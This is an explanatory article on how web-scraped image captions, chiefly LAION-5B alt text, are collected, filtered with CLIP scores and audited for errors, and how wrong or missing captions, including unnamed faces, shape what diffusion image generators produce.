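# How caption quality and label noise in web-scraped datasets shape image generators

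## How web images and their captions become training data

An image generator is a program that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers train it on pictures paired with the text stored with them, which is called the caption whether or not it describes the picture. A large generator needs hundreds of millions of these image-text pairs or more, and paying people to write the captions is expensive. Metaphysic, a generative AI company, estimated that 2.3 billion captions would cost at least $23 million, at one cent each. Developers have therefore mostly taken both pictures and captions from the web, where people wrote the captions for other purposes.

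Most companies that build generators keep their training data private. The best-known exception is LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion pairs that the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable generator released that year, was trained on subsets of it. *Models All The Way Down*, a 2024 investigation of the dataset by Buschek and Thorp, reports that Midjourney, a commercial rival, was also partly trained on it. That is why much of the evidence about captions concerns Stable Diffusion models from 2022 and 2023. LAION's pairs are still in use. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open dataset for training generators that was drawn from 2.9 billion pairs, 2.1 billion of them from LAION's English subset. The pictures kept for the final dataset were given new, machine-written captions.

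### From a web page to a stored pair

Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg for copying one of his stock photographs, and the case made public how the picture entered LAION's dataset. LAION had downloaded it from a stock agency's website whose terms forbade automatic downloading, according to *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, a summary of the case by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Two Hamburg courts sided with LAION, the second in December 2025, and the case then went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The download was one step in a process that LAION applied to every picture in the dataset. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes that process in detail.

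LAION began with Common Crawl, an organisation that has saved snapshots of the web since 2008, recently about 3 billion pages at a time. It searched the saved pages for image tags, the HTML code that tells a browser which picture to show. Google gives this example: `<img src="puppy.jpg" alt="Dalmatian puppy playing fetch"/>`. The `src` part is the picture's address, and the `alt` part is the alt text, which stands in for the picture when a browser cannot show it or a user cannot see it. LAION kept only images with alt text. It sorted the texts into English, other languages, and those whose language the detector could not identify, often names of products or places. About 300 small cloud computers then fetched the pictures.

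LAION removed pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with files that looked malicious, too large or redundant. A CLIP-based filter then made most of the cuts.

CLIP is an OpenAI model with two halves. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a text into another list of the same length. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs. The training task, as Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, summarise it, is to predict which picture goes with which text across a whole batch of pairs. Each correction moves the lists of true partners closer together and pushes the other combinations apart. Afterwards anyone can measure how well a picture and a text match by taking the cosine of the angle between their lists, u and v:

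CLIP score = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score can range from −1 to 1 but in practice stays in a narrow band, and Buschek and Thorp counted only 22,645 pairs above 0.5 in all of LAION-5B. LAION removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. This cut about 50 billion images to just under 6 billion: 2.32 billion pairs in English, 2.26 billion in more than a hundred other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language was unclear.

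Neither cut-off marks a natural boundary between good and bad captions. Buschek and Thorp found that 16 per cent of the pairs, or 937 million, scored within 0.01 of the minimum, so raising the cut-off by 0.01 would have removed them all. They also found that the highest scores went mostly to pictures containing writing that the alt text repeated. A caption can therefore score highly even if it only copies the lettering and leaves out the rest of the scene. Schuhmann and colleagues warn that the small version of CLIP they used may have let through poorly matched pairs and discarded some good ones.

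For each pair that survived, LAION stored an identification number, the picture's web address, the alt text, the picture's height and width, the CLIP score, and estimates of how likely the picture was to be unsafe for work and how likely it was to have a watermark. It did not store the pictures themselves, so anyone who trains on LAION-5B has to download the ones that are still online. The captions are often terse. For example, the best match in a search of the finished dataset for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset had the caption "sun snow dog".

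LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION removed 2,236 suspect links and reissued the dataset as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024 (LAION, 2024). Further safety filtering reduced the total to about 5.5 billion pairs. The new version is a subset of the old one, so the revision did not improve the captions.

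### What alt text is for

According to Buschek and Thorp, fewer than 40 per cent of images on the web have alt text. People who add it usually have a reason for doing so, and that reason affects how they word it.

People originally wrote alt text for accessibility, so that screen readers could speak it to blind people in place of the picture. WHATWG, the body that maintains the HTML standard, tells authors to write alt text that could replace every picture without changing the meaning of the page. It calls alt text "a replacement for the image, not a description of the image", whereas someone training a generator would want a description. For a story set in a field near a house, WHATWG recommends "The house is white, with a boarded front door", because it continues the story, and rejects "A white house, with a boarded front door".

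The *Images Tutorial* from W3C, another web standards body, also bases alt text on context. Alt text for a photograph of a bird needs little detail about the bird on a website about parks, but may need much more on a website about birds. If a picture serves as a button, its alt text should describe what the button does, whatever the picture looks like.

Search ranking later gave websites another powerful reason to write alt text. Google uses alt text, image-recognition software and the rest of the page to work out what a picture shows. Shopify, which hosts online shops, therefore advises sellers to put keywords from the page into the alt text, though it also asks for readable phrases that describe the picture. Shopify pages supply about 140 million of the image-text pairs in LAION-5B, and Pinterest supplies nearly 155 million. Another 72 million come from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations,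 which seems to fill in alt text automatically with words from the slides.

Buschek and Thorp give a swimwear shop's listing as an example of commercial alt text: "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear". This may be useful to a shopper looking for sunglasses, but a model has to learn from other image-caption pairs that "Dolls" and "Swimwear" are part of the seller's name and need not appear in the picture.

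### How captions go wrong

Some images are mislabelled, which means their captions are wrong. Others are under-described, which means their captions are true but leave out something important, such as who is in the picture. Label noise is the share and pattern of this wrong or missing information across a dataset, and measuring it takes a separate check.

The most obvious fault in a caption is text unrelated to the image. Metaphysic found concept art for the video game *Far Cry 4* with a caption that began correctly but continued with furniture-shop terms, apparently to attract people searching for furniture.

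Keyword spam is usually more relevant to the picture, but it mixes the useful words with irrelevant or wrong ones. Google's example of what not to write for a photograph of a puppy is a 28-word string that includes "retriever", "labrador", "wolfhound", "setter" and "cheap dog food". At most one or two of the breeds can be right. Google warns that it may treat a site that does this as spam, but a dataset builder's software has no such rule unless someone adds one. Metaphysic suspects that keyword spam is more likely to pass filters because it is long, like a careful description, and usually contains some correct words.

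Other captions are true but vague. Metaphysic gives the example of a painting of an eagle on the website Fine Art America. The caption gives the action and the artist but leaves out the bird and its surroundings. Such omissions are hard to avoid in short captions, and Li and colleagues found that captions in DataComp-1B, another web-scraped dataset, average about ten words or word fragments.

A caption can also give the wrong name. When Metaphysic used CLIP to produce a fuller description of the same painting, the result described the scene better but named the wrong artist. The same error can arise more simply on a web page, where an article about a film director might show a photograph of the leading actor with the director's name as alt text.

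When a caption doesn't name the person pictured, often nobody has made a mistake. WHATWG gives "The President is sad." as an example of useful alt text for a photograph beside an article about a referendum. It also tells authors not to repeat information already in the nearby text, which will often include the person's name. LAION took the alt text without the article, leaving a recognisable face with a true caption but no name. That caption may well match the picture closely enough to pass a CLIP filter.

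Nicolas Müller, a researcher at the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC who has studied mislabelled data, told Metaphysic he was not sure false captions were a huge problem for image generators. He worried more about models that learn accidental regularities, as in a popular audio dataset where the silence at the start of a recording largely predicted its label. The two problems overlap, because a caption fault that recurs across many image-caption pairs is itself an accidental regularity that a generator can learn.

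### What a diffusion model does with a pair

Stable Diffusion and many later generators are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by cleaning up noisy ones. Aubin and colleagues describe them as having two main parts, a text encoder that turns the caption into numbers and a denoiser that uses those numbers as a guide. The first Stable Diffusion models used the text half of CLIP as their text encoder. It accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the end of a long caption never reaches the denoiser.

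Each training step uses a pair in the same way. The software usually compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, x, to save computing, and encodes the caption as c. It picks a noise level t at random, generates random noise ε, and mixes the two into a spoiled picture, x_t. The denoiser receives x_t, t and c and produces a guess at the noise, written ε_θ. The error is the squared difference between the real noise and the guess:

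‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

The software then adjusts the denoiser's internal settings, θ, slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next pairs.

The caption matters most when the noise is heavy, because almost nothing is left of the picture and the text is the best clue to what was there. When the noise is light, the subject is still easy to see and the caption adds little. If pictures with "puppy" in the caption usually show puppies, the denoiser makes smaller errors by favoring puppy shapes whenever the word appears. This is how it learns which images go with which texts, including which face goes with a name. Training doesn't check whether a caption is true, since the error measures only how well the denoiser predicts the noise.

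To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser, typically tens of times, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

Pictures made this way often follow the prompt only loosely, and guidance is the usual correction. At each step the denoiser makes one guess with the prompt and another with an empty text, and the software exaggerates the difference between them:

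guess used = guess without prompt + w × (guess with prompt − guess without prompt)

At w = 1 the prompt has its ordinary effect. The first public version of Stable Diffusion used w = 7.5 by default. Higher values usually produce pictures that fit the prompt better and look more like one another. The denoiser can make a guess without a prompt because developers blank out the captions of a small share of pairs during training, so it also learns what pictures look like in general.

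### Memorisation, imitation and face leakage

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a particular training image or a fixed part of one. Suppose a dataset holds several hundred copies of one publicity portrait of an actress, and a few thousand other photographs with her name in the caption. A user types her name and gets the portrait back, with the same pose and backdrop. Duplicates make memorisation more likely, which is one reason Aubin and colleagues removed repeated images from their dataset.

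Another user asks for the actress as an astronaut and gets a recognisable picture of her that no photographer took. This is called imitation, a term that also covers new pictures in a particular artist's style. A third user asks for "a woman at a film premiere" without naming anyone, and the actress's face still appears, which is called face leakage.

Whether a face has leaked depends on the prompt, so a leaked face may be a copy of the old portrait or a new likeness. The explanation depends on which it is. A copy suggests that the training data contains repeated pictures, while a new likeness could come from many different photographs of her, including some whose captions don't name her.

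## Checking how often captions are wrong or incomplete

Nobody can read billions of captions, so a dataset builder has to estimate from samples how many are faulty. The builder draws image-caption pairs at random and has people sort them by kind of fault. The builder then draws a second sample for subjects too rare to turn up in the first, and finally uses software to check many more pairs than people could.

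### The random sample

A few hundred pairs are enough for an overall figure, as long as they come from the whole dataset at random. For *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), a study of how often subjects appear in training data, researchers labelled 200 random pairs from each dataset by hand, and the results agreed with their machine estimates. The margin of error depends on the number of pairs, n, and the share with a fault, p:

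margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If reviewers find faults in 160 of 400 pairs, p is 0.4 and the margin is 0.048, or about 5 points, so the true rate is probably between 35 and 45 per cent. The size of the dataset hardly affects the margin, which is practically the same for six billion pairs as for six million. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. The margin is wider for smaller groups within the sample. If only 40 of the 400 pictures show people, a 40 per cent fault rate among those 40 has a margin of about 15 points.

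Dead links can distort the sample, because datasets like LAION-5B store links to pictures rather than the pictures themselves. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) tried to download 12.8 million random pairs from CommonPool, the 12.8-billion-pair collection behind DataComp-1B. By April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links had failed. The missing pictures had slightly more faces and slightly higher CLIP scores than the surviving ones, so an audit done years after training may slightly undercount people.

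Reviewers then need a clear question about each pair. For *What You See is What You Read?* (2023), researchers showed each pair to three crowd workers and asked, "Does the image present all the details described in the text correctly?" All three gave the same answer in 80 per cent of cases, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Workers who answered no also described the main mismatch, which makes it easier to sort the faults. The texts were mostly prompts and descriptions, so agreement may be lower on alt text full of shop names and keywords.

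This question finds mislabelled images but not under-described ones, since a caption like "Sun snow dog" would get a yes. Reviewers therefore also need to ask what important things the picture shows that the caption leaves out. Aubin and colleagues told their annotators to consider completeness and specificity as well as accuracy, although the annotators were choosing the better of two captions, not recording faults. The team paid these annotators, who were in the Philippines, $6 an hour. At that rate, having three people each spend a minute on each of 400 image-caption pairs would cost $120.

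Even a careful reviewer will notice a missing name only if they recognise the face.

### Names need a separate search

Suppose a person appears in one of every million pairs. LAION-5B's 2.32 billion English pairs would then include about 2,300 pictures of them, which could be enough for a model to learn the face. But a random sample of 400 pairs would have only a 1 in 2,500 chance of including one of those pictures. An auditor would need to sample about 3 million pairs for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Searching the captions for the person's name is more practical.

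Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) ran such searches for 800 celebrities and politicians and 800 artists in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, a study of how many pictures a model needs before it can imitate someone. On average, only 60 per cent of the images whose captions mentioned a person or style showed that person or style. At that rate, about 400 of every 1,000 captions that mention a name attach it to a picture of something else. For example, some of the pictures captioned with the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, don't show her. The rate for a particular name may differ from the 60 per cent average, so an auditor who cares about that name has to check it separately.

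A face embedding makes this possible. It is a list of numbers that software computes from a face, and the lists for two pictures of the same person are close together. Verma and colleagues collected up to ten reference photographs of each person from an image search and checked them by hand. The hand check was necessary: all the faces that the software selected for Miguel Bezos were of Jeff Bezos. They then compared the faces in each captioned picture with the references. Among the reference photographs, two pictures of the same person had a similarity of at least 0.56, and pictures of different people reached at most 0.36. They set the cut-off halfway between, at 0.46, and estimated the number of pictures as follows:

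pictures of the person = captions with the name × (matching pictures / pictures checked)

The choice of embedding model matters. Verma and colleagues first tried Facenet, which had trouble telling apart people from some demographic groups. The search also has to cover every form of a name. They found 172 pictures of the actress Thandiwe Newton under that spelling and another 12,177 under "Thandie Newton".

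A search by name can't find pictures whose captions leave the name out. To see how many there were, Verma and colleagues looked for ten very famous people in 100,000 random LAION images, about 57,000 of which had faces. They found 120 matches, but only 6 of the captions contained the person's name, so a search by name would have missed the other 114. They considered the gap small, because even the most affected person, Abraham Lincoln, had unnamed matches in only 0.051 per cent of the images. In the whole English dataset, though, that share would be 1.17 million pictures.

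That figure is probably too high. Lincoln matched one image in every 1,900, which is hard to believe, and Verma and colleagues don't report checking the matches by hand. The cut-off made no errors on the reference photographs, but this test involved far more comparisons, up to 5.7 million (57,000 images against up to ten references for each of ten people). An error rate of one in 100,000 would produce up to 57 false matches. Some captions may also have used another name for the person, such as a title for Kate Middleton, who had 34 matches. The test shows that unnamed pictures of famous people exist, but it doesn't give a reliable count.

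False matches are the main reason this error is harder to correct than the first. An auditor can remove false links by checking only the pictures whose captions contain the name, but has to check every face in the dataset to find unnamed pictures. If the software wrongly matches one picture in a million, there would be almost no false matches among 1,000 captioned pictures but about 2,300 among 2.3 billion, as many as the real pictures of the person in the example above. A stricter cut-off would remove some of the false matches but also lose real pictures, especially small or blurred ones.

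### Personal data in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues used software to find candidates, then had people confirm them. Their 12.8 million pairs were a random 0.1 per cent of CommonPool, so they could estimate totals for the full dataset by multiplying their counts by about 1,000.

Their search for résumés shows how much checking by hand can change a count. A keyword search of the text in the images returned 3,634 images that they could download. Only 805 of these showed a legible résumé or cover letter that wasn't obviously fake, and they could match 168 of those to a real person's online presence. From this they estimated that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such images. This is a minimum, because the keywords miss some résumés and some real people have no public profile.

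Hong and colleagues also tested CommonPool's face blurring, which its download software applies by default using an automatic face detector. They ran a second detector on 100,000 random pictures and found 1,445 in which it detected a face and the first did not. They confirmed 854 human faces by hand; the rest were drawings or false alarms. That implies 100 million to 119 million pictures with unblurred faces in the full collection. Most of these faces are small, though some are large and clear. Anyone downloading the data can also switch the blurring off.

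Names were common too. About 113,000 of the sampled pairs mentioned someone from a list of 48,000 well-known living people, in the caption or in writing inside the picture. Donald Trump's name appeared more than twice as often as any other. Hong and colleagues didn't check whether these pictures showed the people named, so some are likely to be false links of the kind Verma and colleagues found. They also checked 142 pairs that gave someone's full name along with their religion, race or sexual orientation, and found a face in 139 of the pictures. The sample also included credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

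### What a CLIP score can and cannot detect

LAION stores a CLIP score with every image-caption pair, so the score is an obvious way to extend an audit automatically. It is most useful for finding captions unrelated to the image. It is less useful for finding small errors, because most of the wrong captions in CLIP's training described something else entirely, and few differed from the correct caption by only a word.

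The CLIP score does much worse when the error is small. *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) took questions about pictures that an AI model had answered wrongly, and turned the right and wrong answers into pairs of similar captions. The correct captions scored higher on average, but in 46 per cent of cases the correct caption did not score higher than the wrong one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In *FINEMATCH* (2024), a test set of captions with known mismatches, the average score was between 0.30 and 0.35. LAION's cut-off for English was 0.28, so many such captions could pass its filter, although scores from different versions of CLIP are not strictly comparable.

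Word order, negation and wrong spatial relations also have little effect on the score, according to *When Cultures Meet* (2025). For a picture of a man chasing a dog, the caption "a dog chasing a man" could score about as well as the correct one. The score is also poor at detecting omissions. In an example from *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024), the most detailed caption scored lower because CLIP had overlooked the background that the caption described. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a caption invents things, leaves them out, or describes something CLIP missed.

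The likely reasons, according to *RA-ClipScore* (2026), are that a single list of numbers leaves little room for details in one part of the picture and that CLIP's training strengthens the most prominent attributes at the expense of others. CLIP is particularly weak at checking people's names. Verma and colleagues used a dedicated face model because general image encoders such as CLIP can't reliably tell two people's faces apart.

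CLIP scores also miss any error past the first 77 tokens of a caption, because CLIP reads no further. Aubin and colleagues found that standard CLIP scores matched human preferences poorly for long captions, and that scores from LongCLIP, a version that reads up to 248 tokens, matched them better. But in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), Oh, Park and colleagues found that between 22 and 40 per cent of their machine-written captions, depending on the source of the pictures, were too long even for LongCLIP.

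A builder can measure these weaknesses on their own data by changing one detail in each reviewer-approved caption and counting how often the score falls. *CLIPScore* (2021), the paper that introduced the score as a test of captions, used changes like this, such as replacing "bicycle" with "motorcycle".

### Checking captions one claim at a time

Oh and colleagues also describe a more detailed way to check captions. They designed it for machine-written captions, but it needs only the captions and the pictures, so a builder could also try it on alt text.

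The software first cuts every caption to 64 words, so that longer captions don't score better just because of their length. A vision-language model then reads the caption without the picture and lists its claims. A claim can concern an object, an attribute, a relation, a number, a style, the camera view, the lighting or writing in the picture. For example, "Two brown dogs on a beach" contains four claims: there are dogs, there are two of them, they are brown, and they are on a beach. Two judge models then look at the picture and mark each claim as supported, unsupported or uncertain. One is a Qwen model from the same family as the model that wrote Oh and colleagues' own captions. The other is Google's Gemma, from a separate family, which helps to show whether the Qwen judge is biased towards captions written by a Qwen model.

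The results go into five measures:

- the average length of the captions, and the share that fill the 64-word limit;
- how much of the wording in seven public collections of user prompts also appears in the captions;
- the number of claims per caption and per 100 words;
- how repetitive the captions are, including the share that begin with one of the 100 most common five-word openings;
- the number of supported claims per caption, and the share of all claims that the judge rejects.

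Only the last measure involves looking at the pictures. The others help a builder judge whether the captions are informative, varied and similar to what users type.

Oh and colleagues used the method to compare their own new captions, which cover about 490 million pictures, with earlier machine-written captions for the same pictures. The judges checked about 5,000 captions from each set. These are the results from the Gemma judge:

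| Source of pictures | Supported claims per caption, earlier | Supported claims per caption, new | Claims rejected, earlier | Claims rejected, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp (web) | 8.0 | 12.9 | 21.9% | 8.1% |
| LAION-pop (web) | 10.2 | 13.6 | 11.3% | 6.0% |
| PD12M (public domain) | 8.2 | 13.5 | 13.1% | 6.6% |
| Danbooru (anime) | 6.2 | 11.9 | 23.5% | 9.4% |

Gemma rejected more than a fifth of the claims in the earlier DataComp captions, which Li and colleagues made with LLaMA-3. The Qwen judge also preferred the new captions in all four comparisons, and it rejected fewer claims overall. Length can't explain the LAION-pop result, because both sets of captions average about 180 words. The new captions were also less repetitive. In PD12M, 91 per cent of the earlier captions began with one of the 100 most common openings, compared with 10 per cent of the new ones.

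A caption with few rejected claims can still be incomplete. On pictures from CC12M, another web dataset, Gemma rejected only 2.8 per cent of the claims in a set of captions averaging 12 words, but those captions made 6.4 claims each. The new captions made 15.2 claims each, and Gemma rejected 6.6 per cent of them. The instructions given to the captioning model affected this balance. When Oh and colleagues gave the same model a plain request for a detailed caption, Gemma rejected 4.5 per cent of the claims, but the number of supported claims fell from 13.8 to 10.6.

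The judges were least reliable on numbers and on writing in the picture. They agreed with each other on 92 per cent of all claims, but on only 85 per cent of those about numbers and 88 per cent of those about writing. They also rejected these two kinds of claims most often.

Seven volunteers made 217 judgments on a sample of 137 CC12M claims, without knowing which captions the claims came from or what the judges had answered. On the 43 claims with a settled human answer, Qwen agreed with the volunteers 84.8 per cent of the time and Gemma 84.2 per cent. With so few claims, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 65 per cent to nearly 100. In 111 judgments on claims from the new captions, the volunteers rejected none and were unsure about 22. They rejected 6 of 39 from PixelProse, an earlier set that both judges had also rated worst. These results support the judges' ranking of the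 long captions more strongly than their exact percentages.

A builder who has human answers for a sample can use them to correct a machine's total:

true fault rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 30 per cent of pairs, detects 80 per cent of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the good ones. The corrected fault rate is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 29 per cent. If the false-alarm rate is 20 per cent instead of 10, the corrected fault rate drops to about 17 per cent, so the human-checked sample has to be large enough to measure the false-alarm rate well.

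The method has two gaps. The new captions average between 164 and 189 words, so the judges never saw most of the text. The method also checks only what a caption claims, so "a woman at a film premiere" would pass even if the woman is a famous actress. Oh and colleagues note that measuring omissions requires listing what the picture shows and then looking for each item in the caption. For pictures of people, that list would have to include names, which would require the same large-scale face matching that produces so many false matches.

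## What wrong and missing captions do to a generator

A dataset builder can use an audit to estimate how many captions are wrong or incomplete, but the harm also depends on the pattern of the errors. Random errors weaken the link between a word and its subject, while repeating the same error teaches the generator to link the word to something else. If captions leave out a person's name, the generator can produce that person's face for prompts that don't mention them. A single formula explains all three effects.

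### The mixture formula

Call a picture x, its caption c, and whatever the picture really shows y. The probability of a picture given its caption is then

p(x | c) = Σ_y p(y | c) × p(x | y, c)

The sum runs over every subject y that appears in pictures with caption c. The term p(y | c) is the share of these pictures that show y, and p(x | y, c) describes what the ones showing y look like. For example, 90 per cent of pictures captioned "puppy" might show puppies, 7 per cent adult dogs and 3 per cent bags of dog food. The formula is an ordinary rule of probability, so it holds however bad the captions are.

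A diffusion model is trained to guess the clean picture behind a noisy one, given its caption. Many clean pictures could lie behind the same noisy one, so the guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each is. A denoiser that made this guess perfectly at every noise level would generate pictures in the same proportions as the training pictures with that caption, including any with the wrong caption. Na, Kim and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* for models that take a class label, such as "cat", instead of a caption. If some labels are wrong, ordinary training teaches the model the mix of classes that carry each label, so it sometimes generates the wrong class.

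Captions influence generation most while the image is still very noisy, so wrong captions do their harm early. Na and colleagues illustrate this with two clouds of points, where 20 per cent of the points labelled 1 came from cloud 2. Under heavy noise, the best guess for label 1 blends the two clouds roughly 80 to 20, but under light noise it follows whichever cloud the point is near. The result is usually a clear picture of the wrong thing and seldom a blurred mix.

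Suppose a tenth of the images captioned "puppy" are pictures chosen at random. These errors dilute the concept, but they are spread over thousands of subjects, so no single wrong subject appears often in the output. If that tenth are all pictures of wolves instead, the concept shifts towards wolves, and one output in ten is a wolf.

Missing information has a different effect from wrong information, because nothing in the caption is false. "Woman in a red dress" is true of thousands of women, and the model divides its outputs among them according to how often each appears with that caption. The text encoder gives similar numbers to similar texts, so the prompt "lady in a scarlet gown" draws on many of the same pictures. A woman whose caption leaves out her name can therefore influence the images generated for every prompt that fits the vague caption.

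### A woman in a red dress

Suppose 10,000 pictures in a dataset have the caption "woman in a red dress", and 500 of them show the same actress, whom the captions don't name. She appears in 5 per cent of the pictures with that caption, so about one in 20 outputs for that prompt should resemble her.

This example assumes that the model has learned her face well enough to reproduce it. Pictures captioned with her name can help it learn her face, although they mainly affect prompts containing her name. The example doesn't depend on repeated images, since the 500 pictures can all be different.

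Guidance can raise or lower her share. The denoiser's guess at the noise also gives, after a change of sign and scale, the direction in which the noisy picture becomes more probable. Substituting this into the guidance formula and applying Bayes' rule gives the distribution that guided sampling aims for:

p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x) × p(c | x)^w

Here p(c | x) is the probability that a picture like x has this caption and not some other one. Raising w favours the pictures for which the caption is most typical. If r is this probability for the actress's pictures divided by the probability for the other 9,500, then

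odds at guidance w = odds at w = 1 × r^(w − 1)

Her odds start at 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. If her pictures fit the caption twice as well as the others, r is 2, and raising w from 1 to 3 multiplies her odds by 4. They become 4 to 19, a share of about 17 per cent. The table gives her share for other values, including the early Stable Diffusion default of w = 7.5.

| How well her pictures fit the caption | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 7.5 |
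|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as well as the others (r = 2) | 5% | 17% | 83% |
| Equally well (r = 1) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Half as well (r = 0.5) | 5% | 1.3% | 0.06% |

Real guided sampling only approximates these figures. The software applies guidance separately at each noise level, and sharpening a noisy distribution gives a different result from adding noise to a sharpened one. The denoiser's estimates are also imperfect. The table is therefore more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size, especially at high guidance.

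The bottom row matters for famous people because guidance can make them either more or less likely to appear when the prompt doesn't name them. If websites usually print the actress's name, most pictures like hers have a caption that includes it, so p("woman in a red dress" | x) is low for pictures of her and guidance makes her less likely to appear for that prompt. If her pictures usually have plain descriptions and show the dress unusually clearly, guidance makes her more likely to appear.

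The same calculation suggests that guidance removes most random errors. If there are ten equally common classes and 40 per cent of the labels are replaced with a random wrong one, a picture of a cat has the label "cat" with probability 0.6, while a picture from any other class has it with probability 0.4/9, or about 0.044. The cat pictures therefore fit the label 13.5 times as well. In the idealised account, the share of correct outputs rises from 60 per cent at w = 1 to 99.6 per cent at w = 3. Guidance can't remove a systematic error, such as every wolf picture having the caption "husky", because wolves then fit that caption as well as huskies do.

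### Experiments with random errors

Researchers usually test the effect of wrong labels by corrupting a known share of the labels in a clean dataset and training a model on it. Na and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, with lower scores being better.

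With 40 per cent of the labels randomly wrong, the overall FID barely changed, rising from 1.92 to 2.07. But the average of the FIDs calculated separately for each class tripled, from 10.23 to 30.45. The model still made good pictures of animals and vehicles, but often not the kind requested. The mixture formula implies this result, since shuffling labels leaves the pictures unchanged. A builder who checks only overall picture quality could therefore miss serious label noise.

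Peng and Jin (2025) ran a closer test in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*. They added wrongly labelled examples to CIFAR-10 and to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and a tenth as many pictures per class. They lengthened training so that every model saw the same amount of correct data. A separate classifier then judged whether each generated picture matched the requested label. The table's "expected" figures are the clean model's score multiplied by the share of correct labels, which is roughly what the mixture formula gives without guidance.

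| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, expected | CIFAR-10, measured | CIFAR-100, expected | CIFAR-100, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.1% | – | 65.2% |
| 9% | 85.5% | 84.2% | 59.3% | 54.3% |
| 23% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 50.2% | 38.9% |
| 33% | 62.7% | 57.9% | 43.5% | 30.4% |
| 50% | 47.0% | 40.6% | 32.6% | 17.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the formula's predictions are close to the measured scores at low noise and somewhat too high at high noise. On CIFAR-100, the measured score at 50 per cent noise is about half the predicted one. The formula assumes that the model has learned its data perfectly, which a model with few examples of each class does not do. A similar gap may affect people and artists who appear rarely in a web dataset. The FID stayed fairly stable, as in Na and colleagues' experiment.

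Peng and Jin argue that these generators are fragile because a single class label contains so little information. They expect text-to-image models to need less clean data, because a sentence narrows down the picture more than a label does, but their experiments don't test this.

A little random noise in the labels or captions can even improve a generator. Chen, Han and colleagues trained more than 50 models for *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024), some on ImageNet photographs with class labels and others on CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web pictures. They corrupted between 0 and 20 per cent of the labels or captions, mostly by random swaps, and generated 50,000 pictures from each model at a range of guidance settings.

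Models trained on data with up to 7.5 per cent corruption generally produced better and more varied images than models trained on clean data. In one comparison on ImageNet, corrupting 2.5 per cent of the labels lowered the FID from 10.12 to 8.98. On CC3M, slight corruption also raised the CLIP scores between prompts and outputs. With more corruption, almost every measure eventually got worse, although some stayed better than the clean model's. The pattern was similar when GPT-4 rewrote captions to include plausible mistakes.

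Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the model fitting its training data less closely. In a simplified mathematical model, a little label noise makes the outputs for each class more spread out and brings them closer to the true distribution. In the experiments, corruption also reduced the share of generated pictures nearly identical to a training picture.

This seems to conflict with Peng and Jin's result, in which accuracy fell by ten points when 9 per cent of labels were wrong. Guidance may explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues used it throughout, and the calculation above suggests that it filters out random errors. Na and colleagues mainly studied models without it, and Peng and Jin's CIFAR-10 figures are close to what the formula predicts without guidance. The datasets and measures also differ, so this is only a likely explanation.

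Builders don't need to keep wrong captions to get this benefit. Chen and colleagues got a larger benefit by leaving the labels unchanged and adding a little random noise to the numbers that encode them at each training step. This lowered an ImageNet model's FID from 9.44 to 6.91, while corrupting the labels lowered it to 8.44. The best version of the method lowered a CC3M model's FID from 19.85 to 17.93.

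The noise in web captions can also be well above the range in which corruption helped. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, had GPT-4o check the original captions of 1,000 web pictures, and it judged about 19 per cent of the objects they named to be absent. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier range, because a caption with one wrong object usually does less harm than an unrelated caption. The problem is worse for names. Verma and colleagues found that, on average, only 60 per cent of the pictures whose captions mention a person or style really show it. At that rate, the mixture of pictures a generator learns for a name starts out 40 per cent wrong.

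### Training that allows for wrong labels

A developer who knows how labels go wrong can correct for it during training. Na and colleagues use a table of probabilities, such as how often a picture labelled "cat" really shows a dog, and train a classifier to predict the given label from a noisy picture. They combine the two to estimate how likely each true class is for each training example. The denoiser produces a prediction for every plausible class, and the weighted average of those predictions is compared with the training target. This lets the prediction for "cat" match actual cats, even though some pictures labelled "cat" show something else.

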